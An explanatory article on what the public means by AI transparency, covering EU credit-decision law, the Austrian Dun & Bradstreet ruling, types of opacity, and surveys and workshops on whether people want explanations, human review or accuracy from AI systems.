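# What the public means by AI transparency, and what interpretability and disclosure deliver

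## The different things called transparency

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the general ideal that people can see, understand and check an AI system, its use and its makers. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 AI ethics guidelines and reports that no principle is more common in them. Lawmakers write transparency into statutes, companies publish documents in its name, and members of the public ask for it in surveys, but they often mean different things by it. One report on "algorithmic transparency" that Larsson and Heintz discuss listed seven matters to address: algorithms, data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) points out that software designers may even use the word in the opposite sense, calling a program transparent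 when its user no longer notices it.

Larsson and Heintz trace part of the word's appeal to the common metaphor of knowing as seeing, which makes transparency sound good before anyone has settled what there is to see or who will look. They warn that people can also use these pleasant associations rhetorically, for example to deflect regulation.

### A refused loan

Suppose that a woman in Vienna applies on a bank's website for €6,000 to replace her car. A chatbot takes her details. A machine-learning model, meaning a program that derives its rules from past cases instead of having a programmer write them, turns those details into a credit score. Within a minute she reads on the screen that the bank cannot offer her the loan. She might want to know:

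- whether AI made or shaped the decision;
- why the answer was no;
- what data about her the system used;
- how often the system turns down people who would have repaid;
- who is responsible, given that the bank, a credit agency and a software firm may all have had a part in it;
- how to appeal.

The applicant is invented, but a real Austrian dispute is similar. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to a consumer-law commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what the company must disclose,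 so it asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

For loans, EU law now goes further and covers most of the Vienna applicant's list. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires a bank that rejects an application to tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the bank must also tell her so and inform her of her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If she asks, the bank must give her a clear explanation, a chance to present her point of view, and a review. If the bank refused her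 after consulting a credit database, it must identify the database and the categories of data it considered, free of charge. These articles do not require the bank to give her an error rate. The closest requirement is to explain the "logic and risks involved" in the processing, which a bank could do without giving any figures.

Member States had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported when the Directive came out. Austria chose that date for its new consumer credit act, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Spain was late, and in October Brussels gave it two months to adapt its rules, according to the news site Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

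### Five things under one name

The applicant's questions call for different kinds of information, from different people. Five kinds go by the name of transparency.

*Notice of use* is a plain statement that AI is being used. The organisation that uses the system, here the bank, gives it to the people who deal with the system. Lawmakers have found this the easiest duty to impose. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June 2026 that European banks had gained extra time on the rules for high-risk AI, but that the duty to tell customers about chatbots still applied from August. Notice settles only the first item on the applicant's list.

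*Provenance of content* concerns where a text, image or recording came from, and whether someone made or altered it with AI. Companies that build AI tools, publishers and platforms attach labels, signed records or hidden signals for people who encounter the content later. In the loan case, the bank has more use for this than the applicant does, since it may wonder whether the payslip she uploaded is genuine. So transparency can also run from the customer to the company. Murray-Rust and colleagues take up an older distinction from the study of government between "upwards" transparency, where superiors observe subordinates, and "downwards" transparency, where subjects can see what those who decide about them do. A call for more transparency could lead to either kind.

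*Documentation of a model* is a developer's written account of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Developers write it mainly for the businesses that buy or build on the model, and for regulators and researchers. Error rates belong in this documentation, but they describe the model's behaviour over thousands of cases and can't show whether a particular applicant was one of the mistakes.

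An *explanation of a decision* tells a person why a system produced a particular output. The bank owes it to the applicant, though the developer's software may generate it. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act sets out a right to such an explanation for people significantly affected by the decisions of certain high-risk systems. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, and the rules for systems on that list apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output. The applicant can't tell from the wording whether hers is faithful, because a clear and polite explanation can still be wrong.

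*Interpretability* is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Scientists in AI companies and universities do this work, mostly for each other and for the engineers who build models. The applicant would never read it, but it could matter to her indirectly if it let somebody check the bank's explanation against the model's workings.

Writers on AI do not consistently distinguish these last two. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (2023), Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues find no unified terminology in the field of "explainable AI", which covers both statements for customers and diagnostic tools for engineers. The difference matters because people expect particular things from an explanation. Drawing on work by the computer scientist Tim Miller, Larsson and colleagues describe everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. The applicant asks why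 the bank refused her *instead of* accepting her, and she expects to hear one or two causes and to be able to respond. A chart of 200 factors and their statistical weights might help an engineer find a fault in the model, but it would tell her little about why she was refused.

The two remaining items on her list are who is responsible and how to appeal. None of the five kinds of information supplies either by itself. Murray-Rust and colleagues, who study AI in public services such as benefits and parking fines, make a broader version of this criticism about work on AI explanations. They find most of it *technical*, because lay people struggle to understand it; *narrow*, because it covers the model but not the organisation around it; and *disconnected* from any possibility of changing the outcome. They consider transparency meaningful only if it is technically feasible, connects to people's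 lives and supports action.

An appeal seems by definition to be a remedy rather than a form of transparency, so it is clearer to call it recourse, meaning a way to question, appeal or correct a decision. But recourse and transparency are hard to separate in practice. The Consumer Credit Directive lists the explanation as one part of a right to "human intervention", alongside the right to reply and the right to a review, so the explanation was evidently meant to be used in a dispute.

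### Three sources of opacity

If an applicant cannot find out why a bank refused her, the obstacle may lie in the company, in her own lack of technical training or in the model, and each calls for a different remedy. Jenna Burrell, a researcher who studies technology and society, drew this distinction in a 2016 paper. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), she argued that earlier debate had often conflated these three types of opacity.

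The simplest obstacle is secrecy. A company or government agency knows how its system works and chooses not to tell. The law can compel disclosure without forcing a company to publish everything, as the Austrian case shows. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that would deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. There are good reasons for some secrecy. Larsson and Heintz cite the risk of gaming. If every applicant knew which answers raise a credit score, some would give those answers even if they were false, and the score would become less accurate.

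Lack of technical knowledge is a different problem that disclosure alone does not solve. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent its customer the full algorithm, the customer would still have learned nothing. The Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe this distinction with two terms from David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting. Transparency is *nominal* when an organisation releases information, and *effective* only when its audience can understand and use it.

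The remedies here are translation into plain language, education, and experts who read the material on other people's behalf. Policy documents often recommend education, but Larsson and colleagues are wary of it. A policy of "AI literacy" can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities onto individuals, who must then inform themselves about every system that affects them. The Vienna applicant is unlikely to study statistics to contest a car loan, but a consumer organisation or a regulator could employ someone already trained in it.

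Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself, which even experts struggle to understand. A traditional credit scorecard, by contrast, is easy to follow. Suppose a lender gives 40 points for a permanent job and 25 for five years at one address, deducts 30 for a missed payment, and lends to anyone with 60 points or more. An applicant who meets both conditions but has missed one payment scores 40 + 25 − 30 = 35. Without the missed payment she would have scored 65, so the missed payment is why she was refused, and anyone can check this by adding up the points.

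A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs through thousands of branching rules or millions of numerical weights, none of which a person chose. The effect of a missed payment may then depend on her income, her other debts and how long ago it happened, so the reason for the decision can't be found in any single line of code. Larsson and Heintz make the same point about unfair outcomes, which tend to emerge from the way an algorithm and its data interact, so a reviewer who reads the code is very unlikely to find them. The bank can still run the model again with the missed payment deleted and see whether the answer changes, which is close to what the Court proposed. But each run shows only how the model behaves for one slightly altered applicant, not the general rule.

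The remedies for this kind of opacity are technical. A lender can use a simpler model, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Larsson and colleagues cite, argues that developers should always strive for models people can interpret directly, at least when the stakes are high. Researchers can also try to work out what a complex model is doing inside. Or testers can measure how the model behaves over many cases without examining its inner workings, which gives error rates but doesn't explain why the model produces its results.

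Removing one obstacle may leave the others in place. If a lender keeps a ten-line scorecard secret, outsiders cannot benefit from its simplicity. Even when a developer publishes every weight of a large neural network, its own engineers may be unable to explain a given output.

### How researchers study what people want

A respondent who agrees that AI should be transparent may mean any of the five kinds of information, or the appeal. Most of the evidence about what respondents mean comes from four kinds of study, which support different conclusions.

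In a *probability sample*, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers all or nearly all of the population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. This lets them calculate how far the result may differ from the true figure by chance. For a share p among n respondents, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents split evenly. The formula does not account for errors caused by people declining to answer or by questions that lead respondents towards yes. A good probability sample is still the best evidence of how many people in a country hold a view, but it is weaker evidence of what they mean by it, because respondents choose among answers that somebody else wrote and can call transparency "very important" without giving anything up for it.

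An *opt-in panel* consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually online and for a small payment. Such panels are cheap and fast. Survey firms weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. This is a concern for surveys about AI because people who answer online questionnaires for money are probably more comfortable with computers than people who do not. Panels are better suited to experiments. If researchers randomly show half the panel a loan refusal with an explanation and the other half one without, a difference between the two groups' answers is good evidence that the explanation affected those respondents. The size of the effect in the wider population is less certain.

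A *focus group* brings perhaps six to ten people together with a moderator for an hour or two. Participants use their own words, so researchers can learn, for example, that someone used "transparency" to mean having a phone number to ring. Researchers can also hear the reasons for people's views and see which views people keep after another participant objects. Percentages from a focus group are meaningless, and one confident speaker can sway the others.

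A *citizens' jury* is also small, often 12 to 25 people, whom the organisers usually select to reflect the make-up of the population. The jurors spend several days on one question, hearing and cross-examining experts, deliberating and writing recommendations. By the end they know much more about the subject than the lay public does, so their verdict is evidence of what people may come to think with time and information, but poor evidence of what people think now. The verdict also depends on which witnesses the organisers choose and how they frame the question.

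## What people ask for when they ask for transparency

The most direct comparison of what different groups want from AI transparency is *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a survey of 400 people in 27 countries. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith, Chopra and colleagues put the same questions to 250 end-users of generative AI (chatbots and other tools that produce text or images), 94 builders who develop such tools or put them into products, and 56 policymakers who work on AI regulation or advise on it.

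Respondents chose from a list of six the two things that mattered most to them when using these tools. Accuracy and privacy were the top choices among end-users, builders and policymakers alike. Builders chose understanding how the system works more often than end-users did. About a third of policymakers chose knowing whether an output came from AI, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of the other two groups. When asked what transparency should achieve, all three groups ranked protecting private information among their top two goals. The other top goal was safe and reliable systems among end-users and policymakers, and fairness among builders.

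### Importance and availability

Smith and colleagues also presented 13 possible features of a transparent system. Users could encounter six of them while using a chatbot: a label saying that AI wrote the text, an explanation in everyday language, an indication of how confident the system is, a statement of what not to use it for, its sources, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything). The other seven concern the company and its oversight: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental effects, independent audits, benchmark comparisons, privacy information, and recourse.

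Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they had recently used offered it. To compare the two answers, the researchers put both on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted:

gap = importance − availability

Importance is the average rating, converted to the new scale. Availability is the percentage of yes answers among all yes and no answers. Suppose 100 people give a feature an average rating of 4.2, which converts to (4.2 − 1) ÷ 4 × 100 = 80. If 36 say their tool has the feature, 44 say it does not and 20 are unsure, availability is 36 ÷ 80, or 45 per cent, and the gap is 35 points.

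That is also the average gap for end-users across the 13 features. For policymakers it was 22 points and for builders 17. These figures are from the paper's main text; a note under one of its charts gives 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Average importance was almost identical in the three groups, at 82 to 84 out of 100, so the difference lies in availability, which was 47 per cent for end-users, 60 for policymakers and 65 for builders. Only 28 per cent of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers.

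End-users' largest gap was 55 points, for confidence indicators. Builders and policymakers also had gaps of about 30 points for these indicators. End-users' smallest gap, for statements of what a system should not be used for, was still 20 points. End-users also rated sources higher than the other groups did.

Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of power, since builders have the most influence over which features exist. The numbers also fit a more modest explanation, that builders know where to look. About 80 per cent of builders said that their tool provided privacy information, against 66 per cent of end-users. Companies usually put this information in privacy policies and settings menus, where users may not find it. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the survey measured perceived availability, so a gap may mean that a company offers nothing, that it has hidden the information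 in a menu, or that users saw it and found it inadequate.

Leaving out people who were unsure whether a feature was available makes the less familiar features look more available than they are to the average person. Across the whole sample, 121 people were unsure about independent audits and 112 about information on training data, compared with between 10 and 35 for the features that users encounter directly. In the example above, counting the 20 unsure people as lacking the feature would cut availability to 36 per cent and widen the gap to 44 points.

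### What the agreement amounts to

Smith and colleagues conclude that all three groups have a similar understanding of what transparency means, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that end-users feel worse served.

Respondents chose from lists that the researchers had written. A builder who wants benchmark scores and a student who wants a link to the original article can both tick "accuracy" and appear to agree, although they want different information from different people. The groups share a view of what transparency is for, but they may want different kinds of information from among the five. The researchers also held a focus group in which 20 people used their own words, and accuracy and privacy came up again. One participant also asked who would hold companies responsible for the data they keep. But all 20 were end-users, so builders and policymakers might have answered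 differently.

The importance ratings do little to distinguish the groups either, because every feature averaged at least 3.97 out of 5 in every group. But when end-users had to name the three most useful additions to a chatbot's answer about a headache, only 4 per cent included an independent audit.

The samples are a further reason for caution. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and 110 through their own professional networks, which supplied most of the policymakers. Policymakers who know researchers in AI ethics may well have picked up their vocabulary. Two-thirds of all respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, and a similar share were under 35. Even in a random sample, the margin of error for 56 policymakers would be about 13 percentage points, so the difference between their 49 per cent and the builders' 53 per cent could easily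 be due to chance.

Answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) showed 109 people real system prompts, then surveyed them about system prompts alone. They found that 89 per cent wanted some transparency about the prompts. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents picked the three most useful features from a wider set, and 17 per cent included the system prompt for a simple factual question. These results are compatible, because people can want the information without considering it among the most useful.

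In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, who had to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems. One was a program that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work, which Austria's public employment service had developed but never used. The other was a wristband that monitors older people and raises the alarm if they fall. For the first 15 minutes, participants could ask the interviewer anything they liked. For the next 15, they had a list of questions that AI developers and designers had compiled.

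Participants asked most of their questions about the systems' data, and many of their technical questions, only after they had seen the developers' list. The list left out why an institution wanted the system, who was responsible for it, how staff would use it and how it would affect relations between a counsellor and a job-seeker, all of which participants raised themselves. They also asked about errors and limitations without prompting, so for lay people the list was more incomplete than wrong.

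People may rate AI transparency as important even if they had not heard of it before. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel of staff, students and patients. At the start, 13 of the 29 participants had never come across the notion of AI transparency, but 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, so at least nine people endorsed an idea that was new to them.

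### Everything published, little of it read

*Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports a study by the research firm BritainThinks for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Over four weeks, 32 people completed three rounds of online tasks and video discussions about algorithms in public services. At first, hardly any knew that public bodies used algorithms, and some gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example of computer-assisted decisions. They then considered three cases: a tool that scores video interviews for a public sector job, one that helps police decide where to send officers, and a car park camera that checks number plates.

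Participants came to want every category of information published somewhere, though they expected to look at it only if they had a problem. One woman over 65 had no particular interest in how an algorithm worked but insisted that "the fullest information must be readily available for people to look at". This is reasonable. Few people read their council's accounts, but many would object if the council stopped publishing them, because a resident with a grievance or a journalist with a suspicion may one day need them.

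In the last round, participants designed notices for the three cases and settled on two tiers. The first tier is a short description of what the algorithm does, its purpose, and how to ask a question or find out more. The organisation should give it to everyone affected, before or at the moment they deal with the algorithm. The second tier contains all the information and is on a website, with a telephone line for people who are not online. Commercial information and what the researchers called "technicalities" come at the bottom.

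Participants' rankings changed during the study. When they ranked nine categories individually in the second round, contact details came sixth and risks third. Once they had to imagine an actual letter or sign, contact details moved into the first tier and risks moved lower in the second. Some participants thought that reading about risks would only make people anxious, and one said they would rather not know. Many others wanted the risks published, especially when the stakes were high.

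Participants in the BritainThinks study wanted to know that a system was reliable, even though they ranked "technicalities" near the bottom. BritainThinks had put accuracy and failure rates in that category, along with how often somebody checks the algorithm and how long it has been in use. In discussion, participants asked for pilot studies and other evidence of effectiveness, and several assumed that the public sector could not afford good algorithms. Their priorities were therefore closer to those of Smith and colleagues' respondents, who put accuracy first, than the two rankings suggest.

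Participants disagreed about who should read the second tier. Midway through, 12 of the 32 said it was most important for individuals to have simple information about decisions affecting them, 10 wanted individuals to have detailed technical information, and only 3 put access for experts, journalists and charities first. By the design stage, some had realised they would never read the details themselves and began to think expert access mattered more.

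Participants in the system-prompt survey also disagreed about format. Neumann and colleagues found that 27 per cent wanted companies to disclose full prompts and 23 per cent preferred summaries. Of all participants, 73 per cent accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks and 57 per cent that it could lead to misuse, so most of those who wanted disclosure saw drawbacks to it. Participants mainly wanted the information at first use, after an update and in the settings. Most (79 per cent) also wanted some control over the prompts, but only 8 per cent wanted to edit them without restriction. Most took part as regular users, and 44 per cent used AI at least daily, so they may be keener on settings menus than the general public.

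### Answers, decisions and stakes

People's priorities shift with what the system does. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is. End-users then imagined asking it what could cause a headache that had lasted more than four hours. The share of end-users who placed usage limits among the three most useful additions rose from 12 per cent for the pole question to 44 per cent for the headache question. Sources and an explanation still came first for the headache, at 74 and 66 per cent.

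Part of the rise may be due to wording. For the magnetic pole question, the usage limit was a notice that the system was only for educational study support, which does not help anyone judge the answer. For the headache question, it was advice to consult a medical professional, which is useful in itself. The confidence option has a related weakness, because respondents had no way of knowing whether the chatbot's stated confidence of 96 per cent was accurate. They could only judge whether they would like such a statement.

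Builders' priorities also changed when they had to choose between AI models for a product. The share who picked at least one feature about the company or its oversight rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Someone who will rely on a supplier for years has more reason to care about audits than someone asking a chatbot one question.

In Geneva, participants rated the minimum transparency they would need to accept each of five uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 10. Bjelogrlic and colleagues found that the average rose from about 6.5 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for AI that influences treatment. Between these came, in order, a tool that summarises documents for doctors, one that decides who is seen first, and one that proposes a diagnosis. Perceived risk was highest for the tool that decides who is seen first, so the transparency participants required did not simply follow the risk they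 perceived. The increase was also modest, and participants already wanted a good deal of transparency from the least intrusive tool.

The questions people ask may also change with the stakes. Schmude and colleagues report that people who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind a system, while people who saw low risks asked how it operates. Most questions about intention concerned the employment program, and 30 of the 31 about everyday operation concerned the wristband, such as whether the wearer could shower with it. Five people voted for the employment program, six voted against it, and one declined to vote. Eleven voted for the wristband and one against.

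But the two systems differ in more than risk. A state agency would have used one to sort job-seekers, and a care organisation would have used the other to protect its clients. The first group of participants consisted mainly of job-seekers and employment counsellors, the second mainly of retired people. People also have to wear and charge a wristband, which invites practical questions. The study therefore shows that lay people want to know *why* an institution is introducing a system when they have reason to doubt that it serves them. One job-seeker, for example, suspected that the program represented the agency's interest rather than the participant's own. The study leaves open whether perceived risk alone prompts that question.

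Context also affects the most basic request, which is to be told that AI is involved at all. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, only 7 per cent of end-users put an AI label among the three most useful additions to the headache answer. The researchers cite this result to argue that laws centred on disclosing AI involvement, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, address a narrow part of transparency. That conclusion may be right, but the survey is poor evidence of how much people value such notice, because the respondents were imagining a tool they had opened themselves and already knew was AI.

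People ask to be told that AI is being used when they would not otherwise know. Participants in the BritainThinks study wanted a sign at the entrance to the car park, leaflets and radio announcements about the police system, and a statement in the job application. In the first Geneva workshop, before the organisers had introduced any framework, the indicators participants mentioned most often were disclosure of AI use, where information comes from, what data the system uses, and whether a human reviews the result.

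### A reason, and someone to argue with

The Vienna loan applicant wanted both a reason and a way to appeal. Workshops held in late 2019 show how closely people connect the two. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a team from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held three-hour sessions with a total of 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants heard a presentation about AI, then discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and recognising faces for the police.

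Participants gave several reasons for wanting explanations. An explanation can reveal an error, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and give people grounds to appeal. It can also show people what to do differently next time. One American asked how to improve their situation "so the computer will smile upon me". An explanation can expose discrimination, too. Some participants saw explanations as a matter of respect, and others worried that doctors would stop learning if a machine diagnosed strokes without giving reasons.

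Participants also described cases where they would not need an explanation. For example, the reason for a fine is obvious if a camera has photographed the car running a red light. Some did not expect to understand an explanation, or were content if a system had proved reliable. One American preferred a credit system that gave only a score, partly because it was the most accurate on offer, provided that there was someone to discuss it with and a chance to appeal. Most of these people wanted an explanation in order to achieve something else, and some would have accepted another way to achieve it.

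Some participants wanted more than an appeal, which lawyers and engineers usually understand as a way to correct a decision that was wrong under the rules. They wanted to be able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the rules, for instance because of a sudden medical bill or because the applicant is willing to learn what the job requires. Woodruff and colleagues call this *negotiability*. Two Americans valued being able to call a credit card company twice and possibly get two different answers. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same AI system, a rejected applicant could send a thousand applications and be rejected every time.

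No amount of information meets this demand. If the Vienna applicant learns exactly how the score works, she knows which rule she failed, but the rule is as rigid as before. Institutions also have reasons to resist the demand. As Woodruff and colleagues recognise, institutions automate partly to remove inconsistency, which can hide favouritism and bias. Flexibility helps customers who are articulate on the telephone, perhaps at the expense of those who aren't.

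Participants in the other studies also wanted a human involved. In Geneva, Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked participants to sort possible features into essential, useful and accessory. The right to request human review of an automated decision ranked highest, with 84 per cent calling it essential and nobody calling it accessory. Explaining the determining factors, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence followed at 68 per cent each, and information on environmental impact came last at 4 per cent. In the British study, contact details reached the first tier because participants wanted to know whom to ring if something went wrong.

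The Geneva figures come from a session of at most 29 people at one hospital. Most panel members worked there or were training in medicine, and only six were patient, caregiver or parent partners. The exercise also required participants to ignore feasibility. When they later assessed concrete proposals, support for a right to human contact weakened for the most serious uses, because participants doubted that the hospital could provide it.

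In the chatbot survey, by contrast, only 8 per cent of end-users chose recourse, meaning a link for reporting an incorrect or harmful reply, as one of the three most useful additions to the headache answer. A user who distrusts a chatbot can ask a doctor instead. A human reviewer is worth far more to a loan applicant, or to a patient whom a system has put at the back of the queue, because they can't ignore or overrule the decision.

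### Whether learning more changes the demands

People might ask for less transparency, or for a different kind, if they knew what the technology could deliver. Bjelogrlic and colleagues tested this in Geneva by having participants rate the five uses of AI before and after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on methods for explaining a model's output and the limits of each method. The average rating for each use moved by no more than 0.25 on the ten-point scale, while individual answers typically varied by two to four points. Learning that explanations have limits did not reassure participants or make them give up on transparency.

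The researchers infer that people demand transparency because the stakes are medical and because they want human oversight, and that teaching people about AI cannot replace building transparency into a system. This is plausible, but one short briefing is weak evidence for it. People who have already answered 7 may also repeat that answer to be consistent.

Longer exposure did change some minds in the BritainThinks study, though in different directions. One man over 65 raised his trust in the police algorithm from 4 to 7 out of 10 as he learned more. A woman aged 25 to 34 lowered her trust in the same system from 7 to 5, and wondered why such an important change carried risks. A man who disliked the recruitment tool lowered his trust in it from 2 to 1. After half an hour of questions and answers, four of the people Schmude and colleagues interviewed felt they understood the system better,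 and six felt they understood it less well. Some of the six had probably discovered how much there was to know. A few tried to leave the problem to someone else, and one asked whether the interviewer would have voted yes.

### The demands behind the word

Most of these studies are small, and none used a random sample of a population, so they can't establish how many people hold each wish. They do show that lay people use "transparency" for at least nine different things:

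- Notice that AI is involved, where people would not otherwise know. Participants in the BritainThinks study wanted it before or at the moment of contact, and the Geneva panel raised it unprompted.
- Help in judging whether an answer is right, above all sources and a sign of how confident the system is. This is the leading wish of the chatbot users whom Smith and colleagues surveyed.
- A clear statement of what not to use the system for. Demand rose steeply for a health question, though the wording of the options may account for some of the rise.
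- An account of what happens to personal data. Privacy was a top concern in the survey by Smith and colleagues, and British participants cared more about their own data than about the data used to train an algorithm.
- The purpose of the system and whose interests it serves. It ranked second of nine categories in Britain, and the people whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed asked about it most often in the case of the employment program.
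- A usable reason for a decision, which lets a person spot an error, prepare an appeal or do better next time. The evidence comes mainly from the workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held.
- A human being who can review the decision, and for some people one who can make an exception. It was the highest priority of the panel that Bjelogrlic and colleagues assembled.
- Evidence that the system works and that somebody competent is checking it. British participants asked for pilot studies, and some expected experts and journalists to examine the details for them.
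- A full public record, available on demand, which most people do not expect to read. This was the settled view in the BritainThinks study, and the survey by Neumann and colleagues found a similar wish for access to system prompts, with opinion divided between full texts and summaries.

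## Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

Lay people ask for both accuracy and explanations, and most of the studies described so far did not make them choose. Researchers who did make them choose have reported opposite results. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, 62 per cent thought that an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8 per cent put accuracy first. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They concluded that people value AI they can understand, but give up that understanding for accuracy when they cannot have both.

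### What the 62 per cent chose

The British survey has the better sample. NatCen, which did the fieldwork, reports in its summary, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, that it invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel in autumn 2024 and that 62 per cent took part.

Respondents read that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that nobody may be able to explain how a system reached a particular decision. They then picked the statement closest to their own opinion. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which covers the first wave of the survey, sets out the four statements, shortened here except where quoted:

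| Statement | First wave, 2022/23 | Second wave, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Making the most accurate AI decision is more important than providing an explanation" | 10% | 8% |
| An explanation in some circumstances, even at a cost in accuracy | 26% | at most 30% |
| An explanation always, "even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate" | 22% | about 25% |
| Humans always decide, and can explain their decisions to the people affected | 31% | 37% |

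Two of the figures for 2024 are inferences. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports the 62 per cent who always want an explanation and the 37 per cent who want humans to decide. If these were separate groups, they would add up to 107 per cent with the 8 per cent who put accuracy first. The 62 per cent must therefore include the 37 per cent, which leaves about 25 per cent for the statement that an explanation should always be given. At most 30 per cent remain for the qualified statement, less anyone who had no opinion. (NatCen's summary gives 31 per cent for the human option, but that is the first wave's figure.)

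More than half of the 62 per cent chose a statement that does not mention accuracy. Some of them may think that a bank clerk judges better than software, and so believe they are giving up nothing. Others may object to machines making decisions, however rarely the machines are wrong. Only about a quarter of respondents accepted less accurate decisions in exchange for an explanation in every case. The headline figure therefore exaggerates the preference for explanations, but the preference is real, since that quarter still outnumbered those who put accuracy first by three to one.

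The qualified statement is difficult to interpret because anyone who wants accuracy from a hospital but an explanation from a bank could choose it. It was the most popular choice among people under 35, while those aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to decide. None of the statements specifies how much accuracy would be lost, so respondents may have imagined anything from one extra mistake in every thousand decisions to one in every three.

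### Rating and choosing

Nussberger and colleagues first asked about explanations alone. They told 170 Americans that an AI is explainable if its decision "can be explained in non-technical terms", so that people can understand how the AI reached it. Each participant read 20 short descriptions of AI applications and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 4. It was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a human.

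The researchers repeated the exercise with 258 Americans and 246 Britons, in samples matched to each population by age, sex and ethnicity, and replaced "explainable" with "understandable". The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, and in both countries high-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones. The finding therefore does not seem to depend on the word "explainable".

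The next study separated stakes from scarcity by giving 84 people five scenarios, each in four versions. In one scenario, an AI decides who gets a flu vaccine, with the flu either mild or deadly and the vaccine either plentiful or scarce. The others concerned hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on a flight. High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. These are differences of 0.33 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers would generally call small. In a further study, 261 people rated the importance of an explanation for systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72.

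Ratings like these don't require respondents to give anything up. For *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) asked 643 Danes how strongly they agreed that each of five safeguards was important to them, including a human who can explain the decision and a system that performs at least as well as a human. On a scale where 1 means "completely agree", the average for each safeguard was below 2 for every kind of decision, even parking tickets.

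In Study 3B, Nussberger and colleagues asked 112 people to choose between accuracy and explainability. Participants read that an accurate AI makes fewer mistakes and that a more explainable AI lets people understand more about how it decides. The instructions said that an AI would ideally be completely accurate and explainable, but that in practice more of one often means less of the other. People who failed the comprehension questions twice could not continue. The rest saw the same five scenarios in all four versions. For each, they moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable".

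The researchers scored the midpoint as 0 and preferences for accuracy as negative numbers. The average was −0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.41 to −0.30). High stakes moved answers a further 0.42 towards accuracy (0.12 standard deviations), and scarcity moved them 0.30 (0.09 standard deviations).

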